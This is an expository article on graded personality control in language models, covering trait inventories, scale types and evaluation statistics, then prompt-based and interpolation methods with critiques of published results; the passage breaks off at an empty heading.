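# Measuring and controlling continuous personality traits in language models

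## Traits, scales and what it means to set a level

Personality control in language models means making a model write as a person with a chosen character would, such as someone more outgoing or less anxious. According to *Fusian* (2026), a paper on one such technique, most methods so far have offered only two settings for a trait, such as extraverted and introverted. Graded control aims to produce text that shows a trait to a requested degree, which the user can specify in words ("a bit talkative"), as a number or through a setting inside the model. This requested degree is the trait level, and the degree that a questionnaire or rater then finds in the output is the trait score. Whether the two match depends partly on the language model and partly on how well the trait can be measured, a problem much older than language models.

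### Traits and inventories

A personality trait is a lasting tendency in how someone thinks, feels and behaves, and it comes in degrees. Ed Diener and Richard Lucas stress in *Personality Traits*, an online Noba textbook chapter, that "introvert" and "extravert" refer to the lower and upper parts of one continuous range, not to two kinds of people. Most people score near the middle.

The usual list of traits is the Big Five. It grew out of dictionaries: in 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 words that describe people, on the theory that any difference between people worth noticing will have a word for it. Later psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which descriptions go together, and arrived at five broad dimensions:

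- openness: a taste for new art, ideas and values
- conscientiousness: being careful, punctual and hardworking
- extraversion: being talkative, sociable and inclined to take the lead
- agreeableness: going along with others rather than asserting oneself
- neuroticism: frequent worry, anger and sadness

A person's score on one dimension is a weak predictor of their scores on the other four, so a profile needs five numbers. But the dimensions are only approximately independent, so a method that shifts one trait may also shift another.

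Psychologists measure traits with an inventory, a standard questionnaire whose answers combine into scores. One of the shortest is the Mini-IPIP, which Donnellan, Oswald, Baird and Lucas published in *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006). It has 20 short phrases, called items, four for each of five traits. The respondent rates how accurately each item describes them, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). Here are the extraversion items with one imaginary person's answers.

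| Item | Key | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | + | 5 | 5 |
| Don't talk a lot | − | 1 | 5 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | + | 4 | 4 |
| Keep in the background | − | 2 | 4 |

Two of the items describe an introvert, so agreeing with them should lower the extraversion score. The items come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), an open collection whose scoring rule reverses the points for these reverse-keyed items, so "very inaccurate" earns 5 points and "very accurate" earns 1. The scorer does this by subtracting the answer from 6. This person gets 18 points out of 20, an average of 4.5 per item, which falls in the band that Noba labels "very high". Without the reversal, the total would be 12, the midpoint of the scale.

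Reverse keying also means that someone who gives the same answer to all four items scores exactly 12, whichever answer they choose, because each pair of opposite items adds up to 6. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (Song, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) warns that a model that blindly picks the same option every time still gets a plausible-looking score.

Longer inventories work the same way. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, relied mainly on the IPIP-NEO, which has 300 items, 60 per trait. They averaged the points instead of summing them, so every trait score lies between 1.00 and 5.00.

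To give such a test to a model, they presented each item on its own, with a short invented biography and an instruction to rate the statement, and recorded the response option the model rated most probable as its answer. They repeated this with 50 biographies, five phrasings of the instruction and five phrasings of the response scale, which makes 1,250 simulated respondents per model. A trait score therefore belongs to a model together with a prompt, because the same model with a different biography counts as a different respondent.

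In this literature, "personality" refers to regularities in a model's output, so calling a model extraverted implies nothing about an inner life. Song and colleagues ask only whether a model shows consistent, quantifiable patterns of behaviour, and set aside emotions, self-awareness and consciousness. For the same reason, Serapio-García and colleagues call the traits they measure "synthetic" throughout.

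Researchers can also score a trait without a questionnaire. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model, called a model judge, to rate the trait in each reply from 0 to 100. Either kind of score may be unreliable, meaning that it is inconsistent across items, runs or wordings, or invalid, meaning that it measures something other than the trait it is named after.

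### Ordinal and interval scales

Suppose a model scores 2 when asked to be "a bit" extraverted, 3 when asked to be "extraverted" and 4 when asked to be "very" extraverted. Whether these scores show that the three requests are evenly spaced depends on the kind of scale used.

The standard classification of measurement scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether human sensation can be measured. He proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, each permitting different arithmetic, and two of them are relevant here.

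An ordinal scale has an order but no known distances between its values. Finishing places in a race are an example, since the runner in second place may be a hundredth of a second behind the winner and the runner in third a minute behind that. Relabelling the values loses no information as long as their order stays the same.

On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The step from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 25, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit, where they run from 50 to 59 and from 68 to 77. Only relabellings of the form $x' = ax + b$ preserve this. Ratios are not meaningful because zero is a convention, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, and nobody can be "twice as extraverted" as somebody else on an interval scale of extraversion.

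Stevens listed personality traits among his examples of ordinal scales. The scoring rule sets the gap between "moderately accurate" and "very accurate" at one point, but nobody has checked that it equals the gap between "neither" and "moderately accurate". Stevens warned that averages of such scores are inaccurate to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he conceded that psychologists routinely compute them with fruitful results. Researchers who study language models also compute these averages.

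Graded control thus involves two scales, the levels requested and the scores measured, and it is uncertain what kind of scale each one is. Serapio-García and colleagues, for instance, defined nine levels by combining adjectives with words of degree. For extraversion, level 1 is "extremely" introverted, silent, timid and so on, level 4 is "a bit" introverted, level 5 is neither introverted nor extraverted, and level 9 is "extremely" extraverted. They rightly treated the numbers 1 to 9 as ordinal.

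The scoring bands of the Mini-IPIP show how uneven words of degree can be. The middle band centres on 12 points, "high" on 15, "very high" on 17.5 and "extremely high" on 19.5, so each successive word adds less than the one before. The output scores are a harder problem, because a claim that a model's trait rises in equal steps nearly always refers to equal steps in questionnaire points or a judge's points, which may not be equal steps in the trait itself.

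### Monotonic, linear and calibrated control

Papers on graded control often conflate three claims about how the trait score responds to the requested level. Control is monotonic if a higher requested level never gives a lower score. It is linear if equal steps in the request produce equal steps in the score. It is calibrated if the score equals the requested value, which requires both to be on the same scale. Perfectly calibrated control is also monotonic and linear, but control can be monotonic without being linear, and linear without being calibrated.

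Four statistics do most of the work in this field:

- Rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) compares the order of the requests with the order of the scores, and so can show monotonic control.
- Linear correlation (Pearson's $r$) measures how closely the points follow some straight line, and so gives evidence of linear control.
- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the requested score and the one obtained, $\frac{1}{n}\sum|y_i - r_i|$, and so can show calibration.
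- Root mean squared error (RMSE), $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum(y_i - r_i)^2}$, also shows calibration but counts large misses more heavily.

The last two summarise a distance called the targeting error. The table shows how the four can disagree. One row comes from Jin and colleagues, who asked a version of Qwen3-8B for sycophancy (flattery and eager agreement) at 20, 40, 60 and 80 on their judge's scale. The other three rows are invented for comparison.

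| Control | Scores at requests 20, 40, 60, 80 | $\rho$ | $r$ | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, sycophancy | 12.9, 37.1, 56.3, 80.5 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Late jump | 5, 8, 12, 90 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 26.3 | 30.2 |
| Narrow range | 40, 45, 50, 55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| Request ignored | 50, 50, 50, 50 | undefined | undefined | 20.0 | 22.4 |

The late-jump control has a perfect rank correlation but would be close to useless for anyone who wanted a moderate setting. The narrow-range control is perfectly linear but misses its targets by 15 points on average. A control that ignores the request and always produces 50 has a smaller mean error than the late-jump control, because 50 is never very far from any target. An error figure therefore means little without the error of a constant guess for comparison.

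The same limitation of rank correlation appears in real results. Serapio-García and colleagues report nearly the same rank correlation between requested and measured agreeableness for two Google models, 0.92 for the small Flan-PaLM 8B and 0.94 for the 540-billion-parameter version. But between the lowest and highest request, the large model's median score moved about twice as far, from 1.23 to 4.69, compared with 2.37 to 4.12 for the small one.

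A high linear correlation is also poor evidence that the steps between levels are equal. If the score grows as the square of the level, from level 1 to level 9, the last step is nearly six times the first, yet Pearson's $r$ is still 0.975. A proper test has to compare the steps themselves.

Each of the four sycophancy scores above is an average of 100 replies, and averages follow a far more regular pattern than single replies do. Jin and colleagues state that their targets apply to the mean and that an individual answer can deviate from it.

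Of the three properties, linearity is the easiest to do without. If a control is monotonic, a builder can calibrate it by measuring the trait score at a range of settings, plotting the curve and reading off the setting for a requested score. This fails where the curve is flat or the requested score lies outside its range. Jin and colleagues had to calibrate each model separately because a sycophancy score of 40 required a setting of 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.30 in Gemma-3-4B and 1.11 in Qwen3-8B.

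### Where a level can be set

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It converts the tokens of the prompt into lists of numbers, called input embeddings, and passes these through a stack of layers, each of which produces more lists of numbers, called activations. From the last layer's activations it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The weights, which are numbers the model learned in training, determine how it computes the embeddings, activations and probabilities. A trait level can be set at five points in this process.

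The obvious way to set a level is through the prompt text, which anyone can use. The nine levels above are set this way. *SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) also uses adjectives as anchors for intensity, and divides intensity into five factors: frequency, depth, threshold, effort and willingness.

A developer can also work with the input embeddings, putting learned vectors, known as a soft prompt, in front of the text instead of words. Two vectors have an exact midpoint, unlike the sentences "I am shy" and "I am outgoing", but the developer has to test whether that midpoint produces a trait score halfway between those of the two vectors.

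Then there are the next-token probabilities. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, start from the observation that the extremes of a trait are easy to describe in a prompt and the middle is not, although the middle is where most people are. They run the model under two opposed prompts, A and B, and blend the results. In the simpler of their two versions the probability of each token $t$ becomes

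$$P'(t) = \lambda P_A(t) + (1-\lambda) P_B(t)$$

The original also rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The level is the value of $\lambda$. If the extraverted prompt gives "party" a probability of 0.6 and the introverted prompt gives it 0.1, then $\lambda = 0.5$ gives it 0.35.

Controlling a trait through activations requires access to the model's internals. One records activations while the model plays a character high in the trait and again while it plays one low in it, then subtracts the second average from the first. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the result as $v = \bar{h}_{pos} - \bar{h}_{neg}$, a direction in activation space, and uses it to measure traits. A direction of this kind becomes a steering vector when it is added to the activations during generation, as $h' = h + \alpha v$, where the multiplier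 $\alpha$ sets the level of the trait.

Finally, a trait level can be set through the model's weights. Developers often retrain a model by adding an adapter, a small set of weights that changes its behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. *Fusian* describes saving a series of adapters as a trait takes hold during training, then training a second network to mix them so that the output matches a requested number. It uses the traits of the Myers-Briggs test, which, as Serapio-García and colleagues note, peer-reviewed personality research does not accept because of doubts about its reliability and validity. The choice of traits affects what the resulting numbers mean, but the mixing technique does not depend on it.

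### Two uses and four views

Demand for graded control comes mainly from two sources with different needs. The first is social scientists, who want simulated respondents to stand in for people when they try out a survey or an economic game. Yeh and colleagues go as far as "twinning", which means searching for the value of $\lambda$ at which a model makes the same decisions as a particular human player. This kind of work relies heavily on intermediate levels, and a simulated population will have the wrong spread of personalities if the levels are not calibrated.

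The other use is the adjustable assistant. *FATE-5* (2026), a framework for continuous control of the Big Five, is meant for building conversational agents that suit different users and settings. Someone who finds an assistant too chatty can turn extraversion down until it no longer annoys them, and monotonic control is probably enough for that. But such a user will not tolerate stilted text, and *FATE-5* reports that stronger trait control can make dialogue less natural.

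Researchers disagree about the best way to get a usable scale, and some doubt that there is a trait to measure. Some think capable models understand adjectives and words of degree well enough for a description in the prompt to set the level. Others would describe only the two extremes and interpolate between prompts or embeddings, because intermediate characters are hard to describe. A third group sets the level inside the model, in the activations or the weights, and uses calibration to establish what each setting means. Sceptics argue that questionnaire scores don't measure any stable trait in a language model. Song and colleagues made this argument early, using the small models of their day, after finding that many models' scores changed when the answer options appeared in reverse order.

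## The view that words and numbers in a prompt can set the level

A model asked for a slightly talkative character has to work out how such a person would write. People who favour setting levels in the prompt think a capable model can do this, because it learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe each other with adjectives and words of degree.

Two ideas from psychology support them. The lexical hypothesis, the theory behind Allport and Odbert's word list, implies that the right list of words should be enough to specify a person. Norman Cliff also showed in a 1959 survey, cited in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can act as stable multipliers on the strength of the adjective that follows. A model that had learned this from human writing could produce a range of levels from one adjective by responding to different adverbs.

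Prompts also need no training or access to a model's weights, so they work on commercial models, and anyone can read a prompt to see what the model was told to do. Developers already set trait levels this way. In *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026), a model rewrites an Albert Einstein character's lines so that he seems "quite enthusiastic" and "quite joyful" but only "somewhat logical".

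### Nine levels from 104 adjectives

The most thorough evidence for this view comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They began with 70 adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had found to mark the low and high ends of the Big Five. They matched these to the 30 narrower traits, called facets, that the IPIP-NEO measures, and a specialist in test design wrote more adjectives for facets that had too few. This gave them 52 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative".

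They set the level by putting the same qualifier in front of every adjective. For the pair "silent" and "talkative", the nine levels are:

| Level | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | extremely silent |
| 2 | very silent |
| 3 | silent |
| 4 | a bit silent |
| 5 | neither silent nor talkative |
| 6 | a bit talkative |
| 7 | talkative |
| 8 | very talkative |
| 9 | extremely talkative |

A full prompt lists several adjectives after a short biography. At level 7 of extraversion, the description reads "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous". At level 4, it begins "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent, a bit timid" and continues in the same way with "inactive", "unassertive" and "unadventurous".

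The scale therefore has only four strengths (a bit, no qualifier, very and extremely), which it uses once for each pole. Between levels 4 and 6, it replaces every adjective with its opposite. English speakers would agree on the order of the nine levels, but the levels may not be evenly spaced.

The adjectives also cover more than the name of a trait suggests. The openness list includes "unintelligent" and "intelligent" as well as "socially conservative" and "socially progressive". Someone who asks for extremely low openness to get an incurious character also asks for an unintelligent and socially conservative one.

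### One trait at a time

In the main test, Serapio-García and colleagues varied one trait at a time and left the other four out of the prompt. Five traits at nine levels make 45 profiles, which they combined with 50 biographies to get 2,250 prompts. Each model answered all 300 items of the IPIP-NEO under each prompt, giving 675,000 answers per model. They tested twelve models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. These were four of Google's Flan-PaLM models, three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

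In eleven of the twelve models, the rank correlation between requested level and trait score averaged at least 0.80 across the five traits. The exception, Llama 2-Chat 7B, averaged about 0.75, mainly because its correlation for openness was only 0.56. GPT-4o's rank correlations were between 0.96 and 0.98 for all five traits, and its median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at level 1 to 4.90 at level 9, almost the whole scale.

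A score of 1.02 means GPT-4o chose the most introverted answer to nearly all of the 60 extraversion items. Hardly any real person would do that, so the most extreme levels probably exaggerate real personalities. A researcher who wants a realistic sample of people should use them sparingly. But they show that a description can move a model to either end of the scale.

Prompts changed the scores of weaker models much less. Mistral 7B Instruct had a fairly high rank correlation of 0.80 for extraversion, but its median score rose only from 2.32 to 3.10, so a request for an extremely extraverted person produced a score close to the midpoint. Some models' scores also moved further in one direction than in the other. Prompts could lower GPT-4o mini's openness score to 1.10 but could raise it only to 3.38.

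Traits that the prompt did not mention stayed fairly stable. In a 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, openness stayed near 3.00 whichever other trait the prompt targeted. Conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more, but still much less than when the prompt targeted them.

These results are strong evidence that prompts can give monotonic control over a large model's questionnaire scores. They don't justify the claim that chatbot personality can be "precisely shaped", which Cambridge Judge Business School makes in *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a web article about the study. Precision means how closely scores match a target, and nobody has defined which IPIP-NEO score "very talkative" should produce.

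Another reservation is that the adjectives in the prompt match the facets that the IPIP-NEO measures. A model told that it is extremely talkative needs to know little more than synonyms to agree with an item about talking to people. Serapio-García and colleagues addressed this worry by running a separate test on social media posts. Supporters of prompting could also reply that their method relies on the model knowing synonyms well.

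### All five traits at once

A character needs a level for every trait, and control gets noticeably worse when a prompt sets all of them at once. Serapio-García and colleagues wrote prompts that set each of the five traits to either "extremely" low or "extremely" high. Combining the 32 possible profiles with the 50 biographies gave 1,600 prompts. The table compares the two experiments by the distance between the median scores at level 1 and level 9, averaged over the five traits. The largest possible distance is 4.00.

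| Model | One trait set | Five traits set |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.95 | 1.87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.01 | 0.62 |

The two best models lost about 30% of their range and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 60%. Extraversion lost the least. In GPT-4o mini, its range fell only from 3.59 to 3.42, while the range for agreeableness fell from 3.10 to 1.59. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that extraversion is easier because people write about it so much.

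They attribute the overall decline to limited capacity, since a model has to keep five sets of adjectives apart, and larger models generally did better. But some of the decline may come from the prompts themselves. A quarter of them describe someone who is both extremely angry and irritable and extremely cooperative and kind, and it's unclear how such a person would answer a questionnaire. The Big Five are slightly correlated in humans, so some of the 32 combinations are very rare in real people. A test using real people's profiles would distinguish between the two explanations.

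The experiment also left out the middle of the scale, where most people are. For example, none of the 32 combinations included level 6 for extraversion and level 4 for neuroticism.

### Numbers in place of adjectives

Another objection, from *Profile-LLM* (2025), is that prompts that rely on trait adjectives can steer a model but are fixed once written, so they cannot be tuned continuously to a desired intensity. One answer is to write the level as a number, which a program can adjust without changing the rest of the prompt.

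*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) presents Big5-Scaler, a method that sets trait levels with numbers in the prompt. Its "simple" prompt has two sentences per trait. For extraversion, the first begins "People with high extraversion score are outgoing, enthusiastic, and enjoy social interactions", and the second gives the level, for example "Your extraversion score is 70 out of 100". The "specific" prompt does the same for each of the 30 facets, and a third type, "simspec", combines the two. The maximum score can be 10, 25, 50 or 100.

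Unlike the nine-level prompts, these prompts describe only the high end of a trait. The model has to infer what a score of 0 would look like, and whether 50 means an average person or someone with half of some maximum amount of the trait.

Cho and Cheong first checked that the numbers had an effect. They set one trait to values from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, kept the other four at 50, and gave the model two inventories, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO. They tested three open-weight models, Llama 3 8B, a Mistral model and Phi-4 14B. Across the three models, three prompt types, five traits and two inventories, 74 of the 90 linear correlations between requested level and trait score were above 0.85. Phi-4 with the simple prompt reached 0.99 for extraversion on the IPIP-NEO.

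Llama 3 8B accounts for 12 of the 16 lower correlations. With the simple prompt, its openness correlation was 0.49 on the BFI and −0.24 on the longer IPIP-NEO, where asking for more openness tended, if anything, to lower the score. The specific prompt raised these correlations to 0.82 and 0.89. But it also cut the conscientiousness correlation on the IPIP-NEO from 0.74 to 0.03, so adding detail to the prompt does not reliably help.

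A harder test gave much less encouraging results. Cho and Cheong created 50 characters with random levels on all five traits for each combination of model, prompt type and number range. They then rescaled the requested levels and the trait scores to 0–100 and compared them. The table shows some of the root mean squared errors, averaged over the two inventories.

| Model | Simple, out of 10 | Simple, out of 100 | Specific, out of 10 | Specific, out of 100 |
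|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.0 | 31.6 | 29.6 | 30.1 |
| Mistral | 25.8 | 28.5 | 29.4 | 28.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.9 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 32.2 |

These errors are large. If the random levels were spread evenly over the range, a model that always scored 50, whatever the prompt, would have an error of about 29 to 32. Llama 3 8B did no better than that with any prompt, and Mistral and Phi-4 did hardly any better with the specific prompt. Only the simple prompt gave a clear improvement in those two models. Even the study's best result, 20.9, means that a typical score was about 20 points from the requested level.

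Two things could explain why the same prompts produce correlations above 0.9 and errors this large. The scores may cover a narrow or shifted range, which adds error without lowering a linear correlation. The correlation test also varied one trait at a time, while the error test set all five at random, and the adjective prompts lost much of their range under the same change. Cho and Cheong did not separate these two causes.

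They recommend short prompts and small numbers. The evidence for short prompts is good in Mistral and Phi-4, but not in Llama 3 8B, where the simple prompt was usually the worst of the three types. The evidence for small numbers is more mixed. A range of 10 gave the lowest error in six of the nine combinations of model and prompt type, but in none of the three that used Mistral. Errors also did not grow steadily with the range, since 25 was usually worse than 50. I expect people write "out of 10" and "out of 100" far more often than "out of 25", and a model may handle familiar phrases better.

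The approach did poorly at copying real people. Cho and Cheong had 17 graduate students fill in the 120-item inventory, wrote their scores into prompts and gave the resulting characters the same inventory. The error was about 1.8, compared with roughly 2.0 for random scores. If the unit is a point on the usual five-point scale, answering 3 to every item would have given a smaller error. No one's score can be more than 2 points from 3, and most people's are much closer.

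They also had pairs of characters talk for 20 turns, then asked three model judges which character showed more of a given trait, or whether they were equal. A random choice would be right about 33% of the time. The judges were right 45.6% to 47.4% of the time for Mistral, but only 35.4% to 40.8% for Llama 3 8B.

One of their sample dialogues, written by Phi-4, suggests why the judges found this hard. Alex, with an agreeableness of 1 out of 10, complains that dogs are a hassle, and Brian, with an agreeableness of 8, replies kindly that they bring joy. The difference in agreeableness is easy to see, but Brian chats just as readily as Alex and at the same length, even though Brian's extraversion is 0 and Alex's is 6.

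### Sixteen traits and five levels

Specific Attribute Control (SAC) puts numbers and adjectives in the same prompt. Chittem and colleagues replaced the Big Five with the psychologist Raymond Cattell's sixteen personality factors, which are narrower traits such as warmth, reserve and orderliness. Each trait has five levels, each with its own adjectives. Level 1 of warmth is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring", level 3 is "friendly, attentive, genuinely supportive" and level 5 is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". The prompt lists the adjectives for all five levels and specifies which level applies.

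The five aspects of intensity are used mainly for measurement. They are frequency (how often a behaviour occurs), depth (how deeply it engages the person), threshold (how easily something sets it off), effort (how much energy goes into it) and willingness (how ready the person is to do it). Chittem and colleagues combined a phrase for each aspect with three behaviours per trait to make questions such as "How often do you cheer people up?" The model answers each question from 1 to 5, and the trait score is the average. A user sets only one number per trait, so they cannot request, for instance, a character who is rarely but deeply warm.

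They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, first without a requested level and then at levels 1, 3 and 5 of each trait. In all three models, scores for the target trait were mostly well below the starting point at level 1, close to it at level 3 and well above it at level 5. Related traits also changed; for example, higher warmth came with less distrust and reserve.

A model could get this result by copying. The prompt includes a level from 1 to 5, an instruction to operate at that level from then on, and a request for an answer from 1 to 5. A model that repeated the number would show perfect control without expressing any personality. Something like this may have happened at level 1 of warmth, where scores fell well below the starting point even though the adjectives still describe a fairly warm person. Chittem and colleagues did not test the adjectives without the numbers,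 so it is unclear what the adjectives contribute.

The movement of related traits is also weaker evidence than it looks. Chittem and colleagues take this movement as evidence that the models have internalised coherent personality structures, but their prompt states that adjusting one trait may affect others, so the models may have adjusted the related traits because of the prompt.

The comparison between SAC and an earlier method, P2, also has problems. P2 describes a person high in the trait and has no levels. Under P2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for the target trait fell in 11 of 16 cases, and a description of a warm person lowered its warmth from 4.90 to 2.30. These results are odd enough that something may have gone wrong in the prompting or scoring. The two methods also used different questionnaires, which seriously weakens the comparison. With no trait requested, GPT-4o scored 2.00 for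 anxiety on P2's questionnaire and 3.80 on SAC's.

Chittem and colleagues call SAC "continuous", but "graded" would be fairer. Although traits may well be continuous, SAC has five settings, and the experiments covered three of them. Three points can show that scores rise in the right order but not that they rise smoothly, because a model that jumped straight from low to moderate at level 2 would give the same results. Big5-Scaler has a better claim to fine control, with 101 possible settings on its largest range, though nobody has shown that a model treats 73 differently from 70.

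### Tests on newer models

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the nine-level study. It used the same 104 adjectives on GPT-4.1, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Low, medium and high prompts moved trait scores towards 1, 3 and 5 respectively. This extends the finding to newer models, but only for three levels, with "extremely" as the qualifier at both ends. The study is not fully independent, because Stephen Fitz and Peter Romero also worked on the original. Fitz and colleagues warn that they used only one prompt format and that small changes in wording can have large effects.

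Training gives a model a character even without a personality prompt, and that character is often some way from the midpoint. Telling the model to be "neither high nor low" on a trait can therefore change its behaviour. A developer who wants to leave a trait as it is should not mention it in the prompt.

Researchers disagree about how prompts compare with other methods. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), prompts that included sample answers shifted traits more than steering vectors or retraining did, and extraversion rose with the requested intensity under all three methods. But Cho, Cheong and Hongyeob Kim concluded in *FATE-5* that prompting keeps dialogue natural but produces relatively weak trait expression.

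Work from 2026 builds on the adjective prompts more than it retests them. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of simulated social networks, cites Serapio-García and colleagues as evidence that prompts can induce chosen trait levels, but cautions that a level confirmed by questionnaire may not last through a long interaction. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), naming a trait in the prompt generally made it more visible in dialogue. The effect was clear for openness and neuroticism but less clear for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and the experiment tested the presence of a trait, not its degree. *FATE-5* (October 2026) did test Big5-Scaler, but on models from 2024 (Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2).

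No published test appears to have tried all nine levels on a model released in 2026. Newer models would probably do better, since the range of scores grew with model size in both the Flan-PaLM and Llama 2 families. Single traits leave little room for improvement, since GPT-4o already covered 3.88 of the 4 available points for extraversion. A more informative experiment would set all five traits to moderate levels at once, because most uses of graded control require this and the older models were weakest at it or untested.

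## The view that levels should be interpolated between prompts or embeddings

Supporters of interpolation define only the two ends of a trait, either by describing them or by having a model learn them. They then compute the middle levels, which are harder to put into words, so the trait level becomes a number that can take any value.

Researchers used this idea for other text attributes before they applied it to personality. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) argued that natural language is too ambiguous to specify how strongly a text should show an attribute, and pointed to techniques that set the strength with a numerical weight on a probability. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) tried both verbal and numerical control, using phrases such as "a little bit angry" and applying a numerical strength to the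 model's activations.

Yeh and colleagues add a practical argument. Writing a new prompt for each personality is only a nuisance when a researcher wants a few characters. But "twinning" a human player means trying a great many personalities, and a program can search over values of a number far more easily than over descriptions.

The nine-level prompts weaken the premise a little, since "a bit talkative" describes a moderate level and GPT-4o put such levels in almost perfect order. But English has only a handful of adverbs between "a bit" and "very", so words can distinguish only a few levels in that range.

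The most important practical difference between these methods is whether the model is given examples from the middle of the scale. Interpolative decoding computes the middle from the two ends alone. Other methods encode the level in a learned embedding and train on examples from the whole range, so their results depend heavily on where those examples come from.

### Blending two prompts

Interpolative decoding needs no training. For every token, the program blends the model's output under prompts A and B, picks a token and adds it to both texts. In mixture decoding, the simpler of the two versions that Yeh and colleagues tried, the blend is a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, with $\lambda$ as the weight of prompt A. Contrastive decoding starts from prompt A and adds a multiple of the difference between the prompts:

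$$P'(t) = \text{softmax}\left(P_A(t) + \lambda (P_A(t) - P_B(t))\right)$$

$P_A$ and $P_B$ presumably stand for logits, the raw scores that a model computes before softmax converts them to probabilities. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ were already probabilities, then at $\lambda = 0$ a token with probability 1 under prompt A would come out only 2.7 times as likely as a token with probability 0. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, the output would be gibberish. With logits, $\lambda = 0$ gives prompt A, $\lambda = -1$ gives prompt B, and values in between blend the two. Positive values exaggerate A, and values below −1 exaggerate B.

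The two formulas can behave very differently in the middle. Suppose a model rates the item "Am the life of the party" from 1 to 5. Under the low prompt it answers 1 with a probability of 80% and 2 with a probability of 20%. Under the high prompt it answers 5 (80%) or 4 (20%). A half-and-half mixture halves all of these, so the model answers 1 (40%), 2 (10%), 4 (10%) or 5 (40%). The average is

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 5 = 3$$

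The trait score is exactly in the middle, but none of the model's answers is a 3. A simulated person at this setting would strongly agree with some extraversion items and strongly disagree with others, unlike a moderately extraverted person.

The average scores don't show this. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the high prompt, the expected answer is $1.2 + 3.6\lambda$, so a researcher who looked only at averages would report perfectly linear control. A program that always takes the most probable answer would instead answer 1 whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and 5 whenever it is above 0.5.

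The contrastive formula needs slightly different numbers because a probability of zero has no logit. The table therefore replaces each zero with a tiny probability, since real models give every answer at least that much.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low prompt | 80% | 18% | 1.98% | 0.019% | 0.001% |
| High prompt | 0.001% | 0.019% | 1.98% | 18% | 80% |
| Mixture, halfway | 40.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 40.0% |
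| Contrastive, halfway | 7.6% | 15.7% | 53.3% | 15.7% | 7.6% |

Averaging the logits amounts to multiplying the two probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling. An answer gets a high probability only if it is not too unlikely under either prompt, and 3 fits that best. As the blend moves from the low prompt to the high one, the most probable answer goes from 1 to 3 to 5.

But this depends on the tiny probabilities. If each answer under the low prompt were a fifth as likely as the one before it (80%, 16%, 3.2% and so on), and the high prompt mirrored this, the halfway blend would make all five answers equally likely. The contrastive formula can produce a moderate character only when the model already assigns a much lower probability to the opposite extreme than to the middle.

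Longer replies probably make the problem with mixtures worse. Once the program has picked an extravert's opening words, the model has to continue from them under both prompts, and it tends to continue as an extravert would.

Yeh and colleagues found that mixture decoding tended to jump between extremes while contrastive decoding moved gradually, and they used contrastive decoding for most of their later experiments. The example above would explain the difference, but they did not test any explanation. Readers could check this one if they published how often the model gave each answer at the middle settings. Two peaks under mixture decoding and one under contrastive decoding would confirm it.

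### What the Big Five test measured

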